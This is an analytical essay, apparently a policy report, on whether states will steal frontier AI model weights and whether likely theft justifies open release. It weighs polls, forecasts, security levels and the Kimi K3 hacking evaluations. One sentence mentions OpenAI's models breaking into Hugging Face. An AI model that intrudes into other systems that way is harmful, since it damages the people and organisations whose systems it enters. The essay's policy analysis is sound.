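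Dean (2025), one of the story's five authors, explains the reasoning behind it in a supplement, *Security Forecast*. Dean expected the leading American company to protect its weights at SL3 in December 2026, SL4 by August 2027 and SL5 by December 2027. The first forecast looks good so far, since it nearly matches the ratings in the *Financial Times*. The rest of the schedule is much more ambitious than Nevo's proposed program, which would take two to three years to reach SL5. Dean expected a top-priority government effort to go from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months, with help from AI systems that are superhuman at computer security.

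Dean's levels are also easier to reach than they sound. A company counts as secure at level 5 if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating a top-priority attempt to steal the weights in under two months. Suppose a state makes such an attempt every two months for two years, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of success. The company keeps its weights with probability

0.95¹² = 0.54, or 54 percent.

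That is well short of four in five. A two-month test makes sense in the story, where each model is out of date within months, but it would be a poor guide to whether a developer could protect a model that stayed valuable for two years.

The story illustrates the default claim, but it then describes a successful defense. Someone who cites it to show that states will steal every frontier model leaves out that defense.

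### Surveys and forecasts

Dean drew partly on anonymous polls taken at AI security workshops, the closest thing to a survey of specialists on this question. The table shows the most relevant results and a forecast from the betting site Manifold.

| Statement | Who answered and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030 | 27 people at a workshop in Berkeley, 16 November 2024 | 78% agreed, 15% were neutral, 7% disagreed |
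| No company will achieve SL5 unless the law pushes it to and the government helps | The same 27 | 63% agreed, 19% disagreed |
| A government that made AI security its top defense priority could get a developer to SL5 in under six months | The same 27 | 22% agreed, 56% disagreed |
| A US government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one spy or coerced person | 10 people in an online session, 23 January 2025 | 51% chance |
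| A data center the size of Stargate, OpenAI's flagship project, will meet SL5 before 2028 | The same 10 | 41.5% chance |
| A major developer will announce before 2027 that a cyberattack took its weights | 36 traders on Manifold, around June 2026 | 41% chance |

The 78 percent is the share of people who agreed with the statement, not the probability of a theft. Someone could agree whether they put the chance at 55 percent or 99 percent. The statement would be true if any state stole one frontier model from one American company, so agreeing with it requires accepting only a loose version of the default claim. People who attend a workshop on AI security are also likely to be more worried than other specialists.

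The same group gave considerable support to the cost claim's prediction that developers won't pay for adequate security on their own. But nobody asked them whether SL5 would work. The ten people in the later session were less hopeful than the story in *AI 2027*, in which the leading American company is at SL5 by the end of 2027. Dean says he raised their figure of 41.5 percent because the story has more government involvement and faster AI progress than they would otherwise expect.

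Their estimate for spies can be used to check Nevo's example. A 51 percent chance of at least one spy among 200 researchers implies about 0.36 percent per person, if each is an independent risk. Dean assumed a similar rate, about five compromised employees in 1,000 in 2024, loosely based on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. For 50 employees, the poll's rate gives a 16 percent chance of at least one spy, compared with Nevo's 64 percent chance of a leak. The two figures are not quite comparable, because an employee who isn't a spy might also steal weights for money or out of conviction. Even so, the employees in Nevo's example are much less trustworthy than these ten people expected a carefully chosen group to be.

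The traders in Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* were betting play money, and the market doesn't track state theft exactly. A criminal gang's theft would count, while a state's would count only if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta disclosed it. One automated account put the chance of an announcement at only 18 percent and bet against it, noting that Anthropic had said nobody took the weights in the April breach. With less than a month left and no announcement, that lower figure looks more accurate.

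Other forecasts have too few participants to be useful. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights…*, which runs to 2030, stood at 50 percent with three traders. Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system…*, which covers theft or leaks before 2030, had only six forecasters in December 2024. No survey or market has covered the strong claim, which would require a question about the best defense anyone could build.

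### What the speakers know and what they gain

AI developers' staff know their own defenses but usually don't know what a top-tier state can do. A company that says it can't stop states without government help may be right, but it also stands to gain money, expertise and someone to share the blame. Security staff have a more personal interest, because a frightening threat helps them get a larger budget.

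The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had concluded from meetings with employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others that some leading developers had very poor protection against spies. According to Arnold, Gladstone's April 2025 report said that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to critical intellectual property, including weights. If so, the predicted theft has already happened in secret. But Gladstone's business is advising governments on such dangers, and the employees most willing to talk to it may have been those most unhappy with their company's security.

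Aschenbrenner and Dean both expected states to steal weights by default, but they disagreed widely about Google's security. Aschenbrenner reported in 2024 that Google DeepMind, perhaps the best-protected developer, admitted to being at level 0 on its own 0-to-4 scale. Dean thought Google might have been at RAND's level 3 by the end of that year. Given their shared expectation, neither had an obvious reason to overstate or understate Google's security. Both were probably guessing from very little evidence, and Aschenbrenner says he has no security clearance.

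Classified knowledge could make the outlook worse than it seems from outside. Nevo's example is differential cryptanalysis, an attack that could break most earlier ciphers. Academic researchers published it in the late 1980s. IBM later revealed that it had known about the method since the mid-1970s and had discussed it with the NSA at the time. A defense that every outside expert considers sound today could have a similar flaw known only to a few intelligence services.

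The same episode also shows how secret knowledge can help a defender. IBM had designed a widely used cipher to resist the attack without telling the public why. This is a good argument for Rosen's proposal that the government give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. Secret files may also contain the cases Nevo alludes to, in which a state tried for years to get something and never did.

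The people best able to judge the strong claim are the least free to explain their judgment. Neuberger can call for stricter rules in a newspaper, but if she knew of a working attack on the hardware meant to protect the weights, she couldn't mention it there.

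## Whether likely theft justifies releasing weights openly

Most people who warn that states will steal frontier weights want developers to guard them better. A smaller group argues that developers might as well publish the weights, because if rival states will get them anyway, secrecy only stops everyone else from having them.

### Zuckerberg's letter and Andreessen's posts

Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known version of this argument in July 2024, in an open letter that accompanied Meta's Llama 3.1 models. He argued that closing American models, as some people wanted, wouldn't keep them from China, because America's adversaries are good at spying, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from being able to stop such a theft. If models were closed, he expected a few big companies and hostile states to have the best ones while start-ups, universities and small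 businesses went without.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so it can fit on a thumb drive, but a thief may still find it hard to get access to the file.

In an interview excerpted in Cowen's *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event* (2024), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen drew on the history of software to argue that it is safer to publish code and build it to stay secure when everyone can read it. He said that thieves can easily get a company's code, for instance by paying a cleaner to plug in a USB stick at night, and that a company that relies on hiding its code leaves the flaws in place for whoever steals it.

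This is good advice for software, but it applies poorly to weights. Someone who steals a bank's code usually wants to find flaws in it, and the bank can fix those flaws and install the new version. Publishing a model's weights gives thieves the model itself, which is what they wanted to steal.

Andreessen made his remark that China was probably getting "nightly downloads" of American AI research in an argument the same month with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reports that Khosla had asked whether Andreessen would open source the Manhattan Project. Andreessen replied by supposing that AI really was like atomic technology in 1943. He described how badly developers guarded it and concluded that the government must nationalize OpenAI at once. He then added, "Of course every part of this is absurd."

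Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, interpreted Andreessen's post as saying that closed development is foolish. Andreessen said it was absurd because AI is math, not a nuclear weapon, and governments shouldn't control it. Those reasons don't show whether he was serious about the downloads, so the post is a poor source for the claim that China already has everything. Khosla agreed that security was too weak but concluded that the government should help developers improve it.

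### Who still argues this in 2026

Zuckerberg no longer relies on the argument in public. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). His August 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, still supports open models but does not mention weight theft. He argues there that people and institutions will keep one another in check if everyone has very capable AI. He promises "some" open models, which leaves Meta free to keep its best ones closed. Meta also said it was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

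Andreessen's firm, a16z, was still making a version of the argument in April 2026. Its summary of the podcast episode *Ben Horowitz: Why Open Source AI Will Determine America’s Future* (2026) calls keeping secrets at Google and OpenAI "a delusion" because the companies employ so many Chinese nationals. The summary gives no example of a theft, and a person's nationality isn't evidence of spying. It also refers to secrets in general, not weights. By July, Horowitz was making the case for open source AI on grounds of security, innovation and competition, according to the firm's summary of *Ben Horowitz: The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026).

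Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the largest recent statement in favor of open weights, doesn't claim that theft is inevitable either. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by 3 August, ten days after its publication, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, but not Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the statement was a response to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance at much lower cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models at the time.

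The signatories ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They say open weights lower costs, increase competition and give customers more control. They also write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". That is a reason not to rely on closed models alone, and it holds even if a breach is only possible. The signatories admit that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

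Signatories did not have to commit to publishing their best models, and OpenAI and Google still keep theirs closed. They may do this mainly to sell access, so it doesn't show what they think about theft. Other signatories have commercial reasons to favor openness. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) suggests that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz probably expect open models to increase demand. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has the opposite interest.

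### The argument in premises

The argument from theft to release has three premises:

1. Rival states will steal the weights of closed frontier models.
2. Keeping weights closed therefore denies them only to people who aren't adversaries.
3. Those people would gain more from a published model than its misuse would cost.

The default claim, that states will succeed against the security that developers have or plan, gives the first premise some support. But a developer that accepts this claim could improve its security instead of publishing the weights. And if theft is only likely, publishing gives up a chance of keeping the model secret, which would be 40 percent if a state had a 60 percent chance of stealing the model while it matters.

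The second premise is false even if theft is certain, because a theft and a release have different results.

| Outcome | Who can run the model | When | Which version | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | The developer and the customers it accepts | When the developer chooses | The one it offers, with safeguards | Yes |
| Theft by one state | The same people, plus the thief and anyone it shares with | After a delay of months or years | Whichever the thief could reach, perhaps an unreleased one | From everyone but the thief and its partners |
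| Theft followed by a leak | Anyone with enough chips | After the theft and a further delay | The stolen one | No |
| Open release | Anyone with enough chips | At once | The one the developer chose to publish | No |

A state that steals a model has good reason not to share it with criminals or other rivals. Publishing the weights makes the model available to all of them, including states that could never have stolen it.

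The need for chips does limit who can run the biggest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so even at one byte per weight it fills the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore expects misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But a criminal gang can rent chips, and well-resourced groups still far outnumber the few states that could steal a well-guarded model.

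The same limit affects who benefits from open release. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if running models becomes the main cost, having the weights will be worth less, whether they were stolen or downloaded. In that case, a published model would help a state with large data centers more than it would help the universities and small businesses mentioned in Zuckerberg's letter.

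The last column of the table gives developers a reason to wait, since they can still publish a closed model later. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open release irreversible because developers can neither take back access nor monitor use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that they also can't make sure every copy gets a safety update.

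### How much certain theft would change

A simple comparison shows how much depends on theft. Let p be the chance that a state steals a closed model. Let S be the harm it would do with a secret copy, and R the harm it would do with a model that everyone has. Let M be the harm from everyone else who would misuse a published model, and B the benefit to legitimate users. Leaving out delays and leaks, release is better than secrecy if

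R + M − B < p × S.

If theft is certain, p is 1, and the condition becomes

B + (S − R) > M.

Releasing the weights openly is justified only if the benefits, plus whatever advantage release takes away from the thief, outweigh the harm done by everyone else who misuses the model. Even if theft is certain, it does not reduce that harm.

The next table uses invented units, with S at 50, R at 30 and B at 40, and changes only M.

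| Kind of model | Harm from other users (M) | Net harm of release | Release is better if the chance of theft is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near equals already free | 5 | −5 | Anything, even zero |
| Some new dangerous abilities | 50 | 40 | Above 80 percent |
| Helps many people cause mass harm | 400 | 390 | Never |

The chance of theft changes the decision only in the middle row. In the first row, the developer should publish the weights even if its security is perfect, and in the last row it should keep them closed even if a state is certain to steal them.

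If stolen weights later leak, the case for open release is stronger, because the harm from other users would then happen even without a release. A stolen copy is only as safe as the thief's security, and another state might steal it in turn. But a leak after a theft comes later than a release would, and for the most dangerous models, that delay would give governments and companies time to prepare.

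### What delay and a higher price are worth

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access fix a tenth of the remaining ones each week. After 26 weeks,

1,000 × 0.9²⁶ = about 65

are left. A state that needs six months to steal the model can use it against 65 of those flaws, while publication on the first day would give every attacker a chance at all 1,000. Real repairs are less regular, since some organizations never install them, but the delay would still prevent much of the damage.

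In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg himself calls even a two-month advantage in AI "incredibly valuable". He supports limits on chip exports because they slow foreign developers, and he thinks the US government may need "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. If two months matter that much, security that delays a theft by two months is worth having. He also warns that the country could lose its lead if American releases are held back by a month, but a developer can sell access to a new model immediately without publishing its weights.

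Protection also limits how many models a state can steal. One top-priority operation costs as much as 100 ordinary ones, so a state that needs a top-priority operation has to choose its target carefully. Publishing the weights gives them to every state for free.

Someone who says "it will be stolen, so protection is pointless" ignores both effects. Brundage, who supports open release for some models, also points out that some weights aren't worth protecting, but that this is no argument against building the means to protect others.

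### The best replies for openness

A state with a secret copy of a model might be more dangerous than it would be if everyone had the model. Dario Amodei comes close to this view in his reply to the joint statement, which Anthropic published on 27 July. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and security ministry. Zuckerberg imagines one person with a superhuman hacking system, who could break into almost anything. If everyone had such a system, he argues, they would use it to repair their own defenses.

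After a theft, though, the developer still has the model and can share it with its own government, allies and the companies that run important software. Zuckerberg similarly asks developers to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can find and fix flaws early. Such sharing would remove much of a thief's advantage in hacking without giving criminals the model. The developer could also publish the model after discovering a theft. Neither remedy is complete, since the theft might stay secret and any sharing arrangement would leave out some countries.

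Countries without frontier developers have another reason to want open weights. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Open weights would protect such users because nobody can withdraw a published model. This is a serious argument for openness, but it doesn't depend on whether states will steal weights.

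Open models have also helped defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigation, so it turned to an open-weight model instead. The joint statement argues from cases like this that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei thinks attackers could gain more, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense would take years. Software is easier to defend because one repair can protect millions of machines, but *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) says attackers have the advantage there too for now.

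Outsiders can also examine a published model, which helps them find its faults and develop safeguards. However, Rescorla warns that it is hard to verify that a model has no hidden harmful behavior, even when all its training data is public. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) says open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. That may be true for an organization choosing a model to run, but it doesn't establish what others might do with a published one.

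### Models that add little to what is already free

The most persuasive reply is that strong open-weight models already exist. Rescorla argues that restricting them won't stop people with illegal aims, who can easily get copies. The 2025 edition of the safety report found broad agreement that the right test is marginal risk, how much a release adds to the danger from what is already available. When OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on practical biological knowledge. Other leading open models did about as well, so on this measure the release added little.

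Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government institutes got a different result in July 2026, when they compared Kimi K3 with closed models in hacking tests.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent browser-engine flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
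| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was then the most capable open-weight model on the browser test. Publishing one of the best closed models would therefore have given everyone an ability that no open model had shown. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison doesn't reflect those models as sold. It is still suitable for judging a release, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without those safeguards. Open models have improved since July, so a closed model that was too dangerous to publish then may add little to what open models can already do a year later.

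The marginal-risk test can also mislead if developers apply it to one release at a time. If each new open model raises the danger by 10 percent over the last, no single release looks reckless, but seven releases nearly double the danger (1.1⁷ = 1.95).

The case for releasing a model's weights is good even without the theft argument if similarly capable models are already free or if wide access would do little harm. The theft argument fails for a model that would give many people a dangerous new ability, such as making a biological weapon. It also fails for a closed model that greatly speeds up AI research, because publishing it would give every rival with enough chips a head start that would otherwise take effort to steal. For models between these extremes, the decision depends on the chance of theft, which nobody has measured, and on the harm from wide access, which developers can partly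 test.

Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The joint statement's signatories prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Zuckerberg likewise says companies and governments should adjust their strategy if harmful biological uses start to appear. A developer that had kept its model closed could then tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, but one that had published the weights could only hold back its next model.
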